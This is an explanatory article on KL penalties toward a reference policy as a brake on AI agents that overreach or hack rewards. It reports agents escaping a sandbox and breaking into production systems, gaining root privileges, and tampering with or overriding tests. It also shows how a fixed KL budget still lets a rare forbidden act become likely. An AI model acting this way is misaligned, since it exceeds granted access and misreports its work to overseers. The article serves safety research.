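# KL regularization toward a reference policy as a brake on agent overreach

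## KL penalties, reference policies and agent overreach

In KL regularization, developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results and subtracting a penalty that grows as its behavior drifts from that of an earlier, fixed model, called the reference policy. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers first used it to keep generated text fluent. Language models have since become agents that run programs, browse the web and handle credentials, and some researchers have looked to the same penalty as a brake on agents that finish their tasks by means nobody permitted. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) state this idea in the title of their paper, *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, and argue that it can fail.

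### How developers train an agent

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. For a language model, the actions are tokens, which are words or word fragments. An agent is a language model connected to tools. Some of its tokens form commands, other software runs those commands, and the results are added to the model's text as observations. A trajectory is one complete run on a task, including all its tokens, tool calls and observations.

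Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. In supervised fine-tuning, it continues training on a smaller set of examples of the conduct the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens that led to high scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) followed this order. It fine-tuned a model on summaries of Reddit posts, asked people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict which one people would prefer, and used that model's output as the reward. For agents, the score often comes from a program instead, such as a test suite that the agent's code has to pass.

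A worked example shows both the result and how it was reached. A score for the result doesn't reflect how it was reached unless someone has written a check on the method. Without such a check, two trajectories that end with the same passing test earn the same reward, even if one agent repaired the program and the other edited the test.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes such cases in real training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and watching the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the hidden library's environment, reached the program itself and copied the answer into its submission. The submission earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behavior. Another agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with a particular "updated" time, which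 the interface offered no way to set. The agent discovered that its browser ran with root privileges (full administrative control of the machine), used them to give itself the same control, and changed the time. OpenAI reports that trajectories of this kind also received positive rewards, and that probing of the environment became more common during one of the training runs it reviewed.

### Overreach and reward hacking

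Overreach means pursuing an assigned task by means that the people who set it did not permit or would not accept, such as using access that nobody granted. Reward hacking means getting a high measured reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. The two often occur together, as in the copied library, but either can occur without the other. The agent that changed the timestamp produced the post it was told to produce, but overreached in doing so. A summarizer that pads its text because graders like length hacks its reward without exceeding any permission. OpenAI notes that a hidden shortcut is sometimes exactly what developers hope a capable agent will find, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training.

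In July 2026, OpenAI was running an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, in an environment meant to have no internet access. Starting on July 8, agents got out by exploiting a flaw in an internal software-package service. They collected credentials that users had exposed online, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope. OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions to the tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly after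 information about how the automated scorer worked. The case illustrates overreach but did not test the KL penalty.

### Measuring drift from the reference policy

To penalize drift, developers need a number for it. The KL divergence of a trained policy π from a reference policy π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · ln[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ],

where the sum runs over all actions a. For each action one takes the likelihood ratio, the trained policy's probability divided by the reference policy's, and then its logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the trained policy takes each action. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

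Suppose an agent needs a file it has no permission to open. It can ask for access or use a password left in a log. Under the reference policy, the agent asks 99 times in 100 and uses the password once. After reinforcement learning, it does each half the time. The log ratio of the trained probability to the reference probability is ln(0.50/0.99), or −0.68, for asking and ln(0.50/0.01), or 3.91, for using the password. The KL divergence weights these by the trained policy's probabilities, so it is 0.5 × (−0.68) + 0.5 × 3.91, or about 1.61 nats.

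Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence as the amount of evidence an observer who watches the trained policy act, without knowing which of the two policies is choosing, can expect to gather that it is the trained one. Over a trajectory, the divergence equals the expected sum of the divergences at the individual steps. Only the agent's own tokens enter the likelihood ratio between the two policies. What a website or a compiler sends back depends on the environment, and Cohen and colleagues account for this by defining the divergence as the worst case over everything the agent might observe.

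The order of the two policies matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. In the following table, the trained policy takes each action with probability one half, and only the reference policy's small probability of using the password changes.

| Reference policy's probability of using the password | KL(trained ‖ reference), nats | KL(reference ‖ trained), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
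| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

The middle column shows the direction of the KL divergence that developers use for the penalty. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this penalty is large when the trained model puts substantial probability where the reference model puts little. The rarer the forbidden act is under the reference policy, the larger the penalty for making it common, and if the reference policy gives the act zero probability, giving it any probability makes the penalty infinite. The reversed divergence barely increases when the act becomes common, because it averages over what the reference policy does, and the reference policy hardly ever uses the password.

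The usual direction is therefore clearly the better brake on overreach, with two reservations. First, language models normally compute probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so the bottom row of the table describes a limit that developers can't count on reaching. Second, the penalty is much smaller for omissions. If the reference policy asks for confirmation before deleting files half the time and the trained policy never asks, the divergence at that step is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The penalty therefore does little to preserve a cautious habit that the reference policy follows only some of the time.

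### Penalty and budget

The standard training objective combines the reward and the divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives it in this form:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

Here x is the prompt or task, y is the trained policy's response, r is the reward, and E is the average over tasks and responses. For an agent, y is the whole trajectory. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty against the reward. The policy that maximizes the expression is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. The textbook includes the second term because a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

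During training, the model generates a response, the reference model computes the probability it would have given each token, and the software multiplies the difference in log probabilities by β. The penalty applies to each token, while the reward usually comes once, at the end. The reference policy is most often the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, though Lambert notes that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. He describes the penalty as part of most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026. That does not establish how common it is when agents are trained on automated scores for coding or security tasks.

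β works as an exchange rate between reward and drift, so it means something only relative to the scale of the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, initially scaled their reward so that it had a standard deviation of 1 on the pretrained model's outputs. In their experiments on news summaries they set β to 0.1. At that rate ten nats of drift cost one standard deviation of reward, and a response that gained more than that was worth the drift. There is no ceiling in this arrangement: a large enough reward pays for any finite divergence.

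Unlike a KL penalty, a KL budget sets a hard limit on divergence. The developer fixes a limit B and maximizes expected reward among the policies whose divergence over a whole trajectory is at most B, even if policies beyond that limit would earn much more reward. Practical training mostly uses the penalty, but theoretical work often analyzes the budget because a hard limit lets researchers make claims about the worst that a policy within it could do.

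Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per update, raising it when the policy had drifted past the target and lowering it when the policy fell short. Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. This method doesn't guarantee that the policy stays below the target. The targets were also set for continuations of about 24 tokens, while an agent's trajectory can run to many thousands. A divergence in nats is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the text over which it accumulated.

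### From fluent text to acceptable means

The KL penalty is older than language-model agents and was invented for other problems. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to networks that composed melodies and designed molecules. They did not fully trust their hand-written rewards and wanted to retain what the networks had learned from data. Work on dialogue and summarization then applied the penalty to language models, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, still discusses it under training stability, as a guard against nonsensical text.

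Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for using the KL penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, coherent and on topic. Coherence and topic mattered because they had asked their human raters to judge only style. The reason most relevant to overreach is that the penalty keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model trained on ordinary text has few relevant examples for scoring very unusual text, and a policy that stays near the reference policy produces less of it.

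Their own results show how much can change inside that range. They trained summarizers on 60,000 human comparisons with the penalty in place, and the resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Human raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

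The pretrained model, which served as the reference policy, already began its summaries by copying the article's first three words for about 10% of news articles, and the trained model did so for about 78%. This was at worst a mild case of reward hacking, since copying kept the summaries accurate, and it was not overreach, since copying a sentence exceeds no permission. Still, reinforcement learning turned an occasional habit of the reference policy into the dominant one while the penalty preserved fluent English. The formula would treat an occasional habit of using other people's passwords the same way.

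Cohen and colleagues describe the hope that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy will remain very unlikely after training. KL regularization helps in this way only if the reference policy assigns very low probability to overreach in the situations an agent meets, and if the drift that training allows is too small to make overreach likely. The reference policy is a statistical model of the trusted policy, meaning the people whose conduct it learned to imitate, and the penalty measures distance from that model, not from the people themselves. It is unclear whether staying close to the model also preserves human-like limits on means, or whether strong optimization can find overreaching behavior that adds little KL divergence.

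## What a reference policy has learned about acceptable means

A reference policy may favor acceptable means because developers train it largely on records of what people wrote and did, and people mostly keep within limits that no instruction spells out. An accountant who needs a figure from a locked file asks the file's owner. A programmer whose code fails a test usually changes the code. A model trained on many such records should give a low probability to breaking into the file or editing the test, even without a rule against either. A penalty on drift from that model would discourage an agent from crossing unwritten limits as well as written ones, so developers would not have to list them all in advance.

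Researchers can test part of this argument by training a policy on a reward that leaves out some human habit, adding a penalty for departing from human data, and checking whether the policy keeps the habit. They did this in board games and simulated traffic before they did it with language models.

### Games

Programs that learn by self-play, playing against copies of themselves, can become very strong at games, but people often find their moves hard to understand. Programs that only imitate human games play more like humans but are weaker than the experts they copy. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to combine strength with human-like play. They used a neural network that predicts human moves as the reference policy, then searched for better moves without straying far from its predictions. Their method balances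 reward against drift from the reference policy, as KL-regularized reinforcement learning does, but it isn't reinforcement learning because the search runs during play and leaves the network unchanged.

The chess and Go experiments measured human-likeness as the share of positions in which the program's top choice was the move the human had played. A network trained on chess players rated about 1900 matched the human move 53.2% of the time by itself. Adding a search held moderately close to the network raised this to 54.3%, while the loosest search tested lowered it to 52.4%. In Go the corresponding figures were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. The search also won more than 85% of games against the network alone, so up to a point the programs became both stronger and more human-like.

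Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who both cooperate and compete, and who all move at the same time. For a version without conversation, the researchers wrote an algorithm called piKL-Hedge, which maximizes

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where u is the expected score, τ is the imitation network and λ plays the role of β. At λ = 0.1 the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001 it did slightly better than unregularized search in score (by about 5%) and in predicting human orders (by about 6%). Two earlier agents trained by reinforcement learning matched the human order only 29.1% and 37.8% of the time. The earlier project had trained agents both from scratch and from a human-trained policy, so starting from human data was apparently not enough to preserve human play.

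Jacob and colleagues also prove that, as the search runs longer, the divergence from the imitation network settles at no more than the largest possible reward divided by λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. The second bound guarantees almost nothing, so human-likeness at that setting has only been shown experimentally.

In 2022, several of the same researchers and some new collaborators extended the method from search to training. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) credit this work with producing agents that coordinated better with human partners.

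These results all concern style of play. The programs could choose only legal moves, and a score for matching typical human moves provides little information about very rare ones. Overreach involves rare acts that the environment permits but people reject.

### Driving

Traffic is a closer comparison, because a car can reach its destination by means that other drivers would not accept. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated drivers with a deliberately minimal reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The reward did not cover following distance, lanes or the rules of the road, which the drivers were supposed to learn through a small KL penalty toward a reference policy trained on about 30 minutes of recorded driving.

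The next table gives results on 10,000 traffic scenes held out from training. The policy controlled one car, and the others replayed recorded human driving.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play without the penalty | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty made much less difference when every car in the scene ran the same policy. Policies trained without it had learned to drive among copies of themselves, and what they learned failed among human drivers. The penalty also brought the cars' paths closer to the recorded ones. In the training scenes, the average displacement from the human path fell from 1.32 to 0.54, while the rate of reaching the goal fell by about 1%.

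In the 2026 follow-up, Cornelisse and colleagues trained on far more self-play, equivalent to about 60 years of driving, and added a penalty of 1 for collisions and for leaving the road. The trained car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes without human data, and in 0.7% with a reference policy based on 30 minutes of human driving. Regularization also made at-fault collisions less severe, reducing the share above 15 miles per hour from 23.3% to 2.0%. In videos, the regularized cars kept more distance, cut in less and yielded at intersections. They took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the unregularized cars. The researchers attribute the faster driving to the way reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, which favors the fastest route even when speed is not a stated goal.

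This is the best evidence that imitation can carry norms nobody put into the reward, but the "human" drivers were recordings that could not react, and the other test traffic followed simple programmed rules. A poor reference can also do harm. A reference policy based on only 10 minutes of data raised the total collision rate among recorded drivers from 2.7% with no reference to 3.9%. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the properties of the reference policy affect the result.

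Both driving studies also reversed the usual penalty, using KL(reference ‖ trained), which averages over the reference policy's actions. Suppose the reference policy yields half the time at some junction, and after training the car yields one time in a thousand. The reversed divergence is about 2.76 nats, while the usual one is about 0.69. The reversed penalty is therefore much better at preserving a common courtesy but, as the password example showed, much worse at stopping a rare act from becoming common. Jacob and colleagues, who used one direction in Diplomacy and the other in chess and Go, found that the exact form mattered little for their purposes, but it could matter a great deal for overreach.

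The 2024 study also found that the recorded human actions, when replayed in the simulator, took the car off the road more than 12% of the time, partly because of noise in the data. The trained policy left the road in only 2% to 4% of cases. Cornelisse and Vinitsky reasonably count this as a success, since reinforcement learning corrected errors in its reference. But it corrected them because leaving the road lowered reward, and it puts the same pressure on good human habits that lower reward.

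The norms also differ in how often they appear in the data. Half an hour of driving contains many examples of keeping a distance or giving way. People respect others' credentials mostly by not using them, and a log of office work seldom records a password that someone decided not to use. A model has to infer such limits from the absence of examples, which is weaker evidence than frequent examples of a habit.

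### A penalty and an adversary

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) similarly ask how to train language models on a score that a program can check while preserving the qualities of human work that no program measures. Their bug-fixing experiment shows a mild form of the problem. Human programmers usually repair a faulty program with a small edit. The researchers told their model to correct the code without rewriting everything from scratch, then trained it on whether the result passed the tests. The model learned to rewrite programs from scratch anyway.

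The obvious remedy is to fine-tune a model on demonstrations and then penalize drift from the fine-tuned model during reinforcement learning. The researchers tried this with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In story writing, the reward was another model's judgment of whether a story beat one written by a person. They measured human-likeness by comparing how often features such as tone and pacing appeared in the model's stories and in human ones. The larger β was, the closer the model's stories stayed to human stories and the less their win rate improved.

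Their alternative trains two models together. A generator writes responses, and a discriminator learns to tell the generator's responses from the demonstrations. The generator's reward is

R = (1 if the response passes the check, otherwise 0) × D,

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. A failed response earns nothing however human it looks, and a passing response earns little if the discriminator recognizes it as the generator's work. If the generator overuses some trick, the trick becomes a sign of machine origin and its reward falls. For an ideal discriminator, D equals the demonstrations' probability of a response divided by the sum of that probability and the generator's.

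With this reward, bug-fixing accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed about as small as human ones. In story writing, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, and the stories stayed closer to human ones than those produced under any of the KL settings.

The researchers then tested reward hacking on a task introduced in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It receives and returns two files, one for its answer and one containing the test, so it can pass by rewriting the test. Such tampering is only one kind of overreach. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and tampered with the test in 10% of them. After reinforcement learning, the model hacked more than 96% of the time at all three values of β. With the adversarial reward, it hacked 1% of the time.

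An idealized calculation shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the reference policy tampers in 10% of its attempts, as the demonstrations do, and training raises this to 96%. That change alone adds about 2 nats of divergence, which at β = 0.01 reduces the reward by about 0.02, while passing a test adds 1. Under the adversarial method, if 90% of the generator's passing responses tamper with the test, an ideal discriminator gives a tampered response a D of 0.1 and an honest one a D of 0.9, so honest work receives nine times the reward. The penalty for a common hack is part of the reward itself and grows as the hack becomes more common.

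This calculation doesn't fully explain the result, because exact imitation of the demonstrations would settle at 10% tampering and the adversarial method ended well below that. The method also showed a brief period of hacking early in training, and Damani and colleagues do not claim that it will always prevent reward hacking. It needs demonstrations of mostly desirable behavior, it can be unstable, and its success depends on which features of a response the discriminator receives. When they gave the discriminator whole stories instead of summaries of plot, style and tone, it relied on length, and training became less stable.

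Their explanation for the KL penalty's failure is that human-likeness is a property of whole responses, while the penalty is computed token by token. A hacked answer can therefore stay close to the reference policy by reusing many of its words and local patterns. This explanation is only partly right. Because the penalty adds up over all the tokens, a response that the reference policy would almost never produce still incurs a large one. The penalty was small here because the demonstrations had made tampering a fairly likely response for the reference policy. The experiment also tested coefficients only up to β = 0.01. A much larger coefficient might have suppressed the hack, but it would probably have suppressed most of the learning too.

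### Cheating in the reference policy's own data

Language models learn from accounts of misconduct as well as examples of good conduct. Pretraining text includes crime novels, reports on computer break-ins, advice on cheating on exams, and programs that return a hard-coded answer. A model that predicts this text well has to give cheating a substantial probability wherever the context makes it likely. For an agent, that context could be a failing test, a deadline and a known loophole.

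Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model new misconduct, as Khalifa and colleagues found by accident. They asked o4-mini for about 16,000 worked solutions to their number task, and it sometimes changed the test when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed, as many developers do. About 1.2% of the 15,599 that remained were hacks.

They first trained eight open-weight models by reinforcement learning without these demonstrations. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack anyway, while the other six got better at the real task. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to hack on the contaminated demonstrations and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking rates started near zero, but those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90% during training and passed 96% in the final evaluation.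 Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models remained below 20%.

To separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of the amount of data, the researchers trained three small models on sets of 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Higher shares made hacking start earlier. One model ended with a hacking rate near 80% at every share. The other two ended at about 19% and 40% with the 5% set, and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger shares.

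The demonstrations also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always replaced the checking function with one that approved everything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone, left the test as it was and changed the target number to one it could reach. The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a monitoring model judged that 41% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing solutions were hacks after training, up from 4% in the original model. Most of these hacks hard-coded the answers the visible tests expected.

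When the researchers removed the hacked demonstrations before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model hardly hacked during reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on the real task reached about 78%, the best result among the remedies they compared. This filtering requires knowing which demonstrations are hacks, which is easy to establish for arithmetic but much harder for a long record of office work.

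Khalifa and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their training settings, so their experiment does not test the penalty. It does show that a low rate of hacking before reinforcement learning does not guarantee a low rate afterward. A developer who measured these models before that training would have seen almost no hacking and might have considered them safe reference policies. The task again covers only test tampering, in an overt form that takes a single turn.

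### Which model to use as the reference

The pretrained model and the supervised model have learned different limits. The pretrained model was trained on the widest range of human text but had none of the later safety training. If the KL penalty uses it as the reference, every refusal and request for confirmation that supervised training added counts as drift, and the penalty pushes the agent to drop these behaviors.

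Suppose that in 1 out of 20 attempts at some task, the pretrained model would use a password it had found, and that supervised training has reduced this rate to 1 in 2,000. Reinforcement learning now favors using the password half the time. The KL divergence at that rate is about 0.83 nats from the pretrained model and about 3.11 nats from the supervised model. With the pretrained model as the reference and no reward at stake, the penalty alone would pull the supervised model's rate back up from 1 in 2,000 toward 1 in 20.

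This favors the supervised model when its demonstrations are sound. In Countdown-Code, some models began to hack only after the contaminated fine-tuning. For those models, the version from before fine-tuning would probably have been the better reference, though nobody tested that directly. Supervised training can also produce a poor copy of good demonstrations. In the story experiment, Damani and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human stories moved the model's output further from the human distribution of features, because its stories lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops. Staying close to that model would not have kept a policy close to human writing.

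### Situations outside the demonstrations

A reference policy also gives probabilities for situations that its training data never covered, and these can be badly wrong. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this with simulated robots that walk, turn a pen in one hand or open a door. The reference policy was a neural network that predicted a mean μ₀ and a variance σ₀², a measure of uncertainty, for continuous actions. In unfamiliar situations, the variance shrank almost to zero when it should have grown, so the policy put nearly all its probability on actions close to the mean, even though the training data gave no evidence for them.

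The penalty is very sensitive to this error. When both policies are normal distributions, the divergence contains the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²),

where μ is the trained policy's mean. If the two means differ by 0.1, this term is 0.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 5 nats at a variance of 0.001. False certainty thus increases the penalty tenfold although the disagreement is the same, and the agent gets pulled hard toward an action that may be poor. When the researchers kept the reference policy's mean actions fixed and reduced only its variance, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and training became unstable or stalled.

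The researchers replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases for inputs far from its training data. In the door-opening task, they gave every reference policy the same mean actions and varied only the uncertainty estimates. The agent succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process and at most 20% of the time with the neural-network estimates. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem.

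These experiments used no language models, and a distribution over tokens may fail differently. In an unfamiliar situation, a language model could put nearly all its probability on one action without good reason, and the penalty would then hold the agent to an arbitrary choice. It could also spread its probability over many actions, including forbidden ones, and the penalty would then do little to discourage them. In either case, the strength of the penalty would no longer reflect what people would accept. Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result, that an imitator cannot rule out conduct that the people it imitates would avoid.

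### Sentences and plans

The forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* briefly covers the disagreement over what the penalty protects. The opening post describes a thought experiment about a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner requests. Asked to get the owner's mother out of a burning building, it blows up the building and throws her body clear. The writer suggests that game-playing programs of the 2010s often found solutions like this and that language models rarely do, possibly because modern training methods shift probability a little at a time between actions the model already takes. Such a model would not find the explosion, even if it would earn a high reward, unless similar strategies had already worked for it. The writer adds that this makes such solutions less likely but still possible, and that limiting changes in outcomes would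 be better than limiting changes in actions.

A reply in the discussion disputes how much the KL penalty protects against overreach, arguing that it works mostly from sentence to sentence. On this view, the penalty keeps the text from turning into gibberish but does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can produce fluent paragraphs that end in blatant reward hacking.

The formula applies to plans as well as sentences, since making a plan common adds many nats of KL divergence if the reference policy would almost never carry it out. The reply is still right about plans with some precedent. If the reference policy starts down a forbidden route once in 100 attempts, an agent that always takes that route, and then continues as the reference policy would, diverges by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Almost all of the divergence comes from the few tokens where the agent commits to the route,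 and the rest of the plan adds very little, however long it is. Test tampering fits this description, since the models in these experiments had either seen it done or quickly found it themselves.

The opening argument is more convincing for strategies without precedent, and it has some experimental support. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends toward solutions that diverge little from the starting model, and that it preserves earlier knowledge and skills better than supervised fine-tuning does. But they measured capabilities, and a model could keep all of its capabilities while losing its restraint. Several of the methods that the forum writer surveys also limit only how far each update moves from the previous policy. A long series of small updates can end far from the starting policy, and each success along the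 way gives a new strategy a precedent for later updates.

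## How much overreach a KL budget allows

Making a rare act common always costs some KL divergence, and two numbers determine the least it can cost. Let p be the probability that the reference policy commits some overreaching act during a trajectory, such as using a password it has found, and let r be the probability of the same act after reinforcement learning. Over the whole trajectory, the trained policy must then diverge from the reference policy by at least

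d(r ‖ p) = r · ln(r/p) + (1 − r) · ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)]

nats. From p and the KL budget, one can work out the highest probability the budget allows for the act, without knowing the reward or the training method.

### Why the divergence cannot be smaller

The expression is the KL divergence between two distributions that have only two outcomes each, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives it in the same form. Here the outcomes are that a trajectory contains the overreaching act or that it doesn't. Real trajectories differ in countless other ways, but sorting them into these two groups splits the full divergence into three parts:

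KL(π ‖ π_ref) = d(r ‖ p) + r · KL(among trajectories with the act) + (1 − r) · KL(among trajectories without it).

The second part compares how the two policies spread their probability over the ways of committing the act, and the third does the same for all other trajectories. Neither can be negative, so the total is never less than d(r ‖ p). Anything else the agent learns, such as writing better code or using a different tone, can only add to this minimum.

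This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) explains that grouping observations should not make two distributions easier to tell apart. An observer who learns only whether the agent used the password has no more evidence about which policy was acting than one who reads the entire log.

The divergence equals the bound when the trained policy differs from the reference policy only in how often it overreaches. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) derives a similar split for agents whose text a program decodes into actions. The divergence between the full texts is the divergence between the chosen actions plus the average divergence between the wordings of each action. If the reward depends only on the action, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's wording. The penalty therefore favors overreach in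 the reference policy's usual style, which keeps the divergence close to the minimum.

Sometimes no policy can reach the bound. An agent can't use a password that no log contains. If the act depends partly on luck, the agent may need more drift than the formula gives, or no amount of drift may be enough. The bound shows what a budget rules out, but not everything else is necessarily achievable.

As r approaches 1, the cost approaches ln(1/p), so each further factor of ten in rarity adds only 2.3 nats.

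### Three examples

The table applies the formula to two budgets.

| Reference policy's probability of the act | Nats needed to make it near-certain | Highest probability within 1 nat | Highest probability within 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 27.6 | 4.3% | 39% |
| 1 in 10^100 | 230 | 0.4% | 4.4% |

An act with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy can reach a probability of about 76% within a budget of 10 nats. Its likelihood ratio is then about 760,000, with a logarithm of 13.5. Weighted by 0.76, this contributes 10.3 nats, and the trajectories without the act, which have become less likely, bring the total down to 10. The budget limits only the average log ratio, so the ratio for any single act can still be very large. A quantilizer, an agent that samples from the best-scoring fraction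 of what the reference policy would do, could raise the same act to only about 2.2% within the same budget.

The second example works backward, starting with a developer who has a 10-nat budget and wants to guarantee that the probability of some act stays at or below 1%. Solving d(0.01 ‖ p) = 10 for p shows that the reference policy must give the act a probability of at most about e^−1006, or roughly 1 in 10^437. An act as unlikely under the reference policy as guessing a 128-bit cryptographic key on the first attempt could reach a probability of about 12% within this budget.

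A simpler bound explains why the requirement is so extreme. With a budget of B nats, r can't exceed

(B + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

The ceiling falls with the logarithm of the reference probability p, so halving the ceiling requires roughly squaring p. Reducing p from one in a million to one in a trillion only lowers the ceiling from 76% to 39%.

In the third example, a training run on programming problems, the small model Qwen3-4B tried to override the function that ran its tests in 0.09% of its answers before reinforcement learning and in about 93% afterward. The formula gives 0.93 × ln(0.93/0.0009) + 0.07 × ln(0.07/0.9991), or about 6.3 nats. This is a lower bound on the full KL divergence, which would also include everything else the model learned. The figure is only approximate if the two rates come from different sets of problems, as they may. Overriding tests is only one kind of overreach,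 but the example shows that a change from almost never to almost always can fit within a budget of 10 nats.

The relevant p is the one for the task the agent is working on. An average rate of one in a million could come from a 1% rate on one task in 10,000 and a zero rate on the rest. On that one task, making the act near-certain requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats instead of 13.8. A developer who measures the reference policy only on ordinary tasks could therefore greatly overestimate the KL divergence needed for overreach on an unusual one.

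Training may never find an act that the KL budget permits. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model tries, and a run of 50,000 attempts has only about a 5% chance of including an act that occurs once in a million attempts. An act that occurs in 0.09% of attempts would appear about 45 times in the same run, even if training never made it more common. Rare acts may therefore stay rare because the model seldom tries them, rather than because of the KL budget.

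### Why per-token figures mislead

Over a trajectory of 20,000 tokens, 10 nats average only 0.0005 nats per token, but the agent can use all 10 nats at the one point where it decides whether to use the password.

Cohen and colleagues observed this pattern in an experiment with a hard budget. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The reference policy was the Mixtral base model, which also wrote the student's lines. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, so budgets of 10 and 20 nats averaged about 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Staying silent after the switch added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used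 almost all its budget on the same switch, with moderate success. Saying nothing did not exceed the agent's permissions, so this was reward hacking but not overreach.

Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversation but kept the total KL budget fixed, which lowered the average divergence per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although the lower average might be expected to make the agent behave more like the reference policy. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence.

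A per-token limit also becomes looser as the trajectory gets longer. A limit of 0.0005 nats per token allows a total of 10 nats over 20,000 tokens and 100 nats over 200,000. A longer trajectory can also reduce the KL divergence needed for overreach, because it offers more opportunities to overreach. If the reference policy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of overreaching at each of 10,000 steps, its chance of overreaching at least once is about 1%. Making overreach near-certain at one particular step would take 13.8 nats, but making it near-certain at some step takes only about 4.6.

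Averaging over tasks hides the same problem. If the mean divergence is 0.5 nats per trajectory, an agent could match the reference policy on 19 tasks out of 20 and diverge by 10 nats on the last, which is enough to raise the probability of an act on that task from one in a million to 76%. Only a separate limit on each trajectory rules this out.

### Drift in trained models

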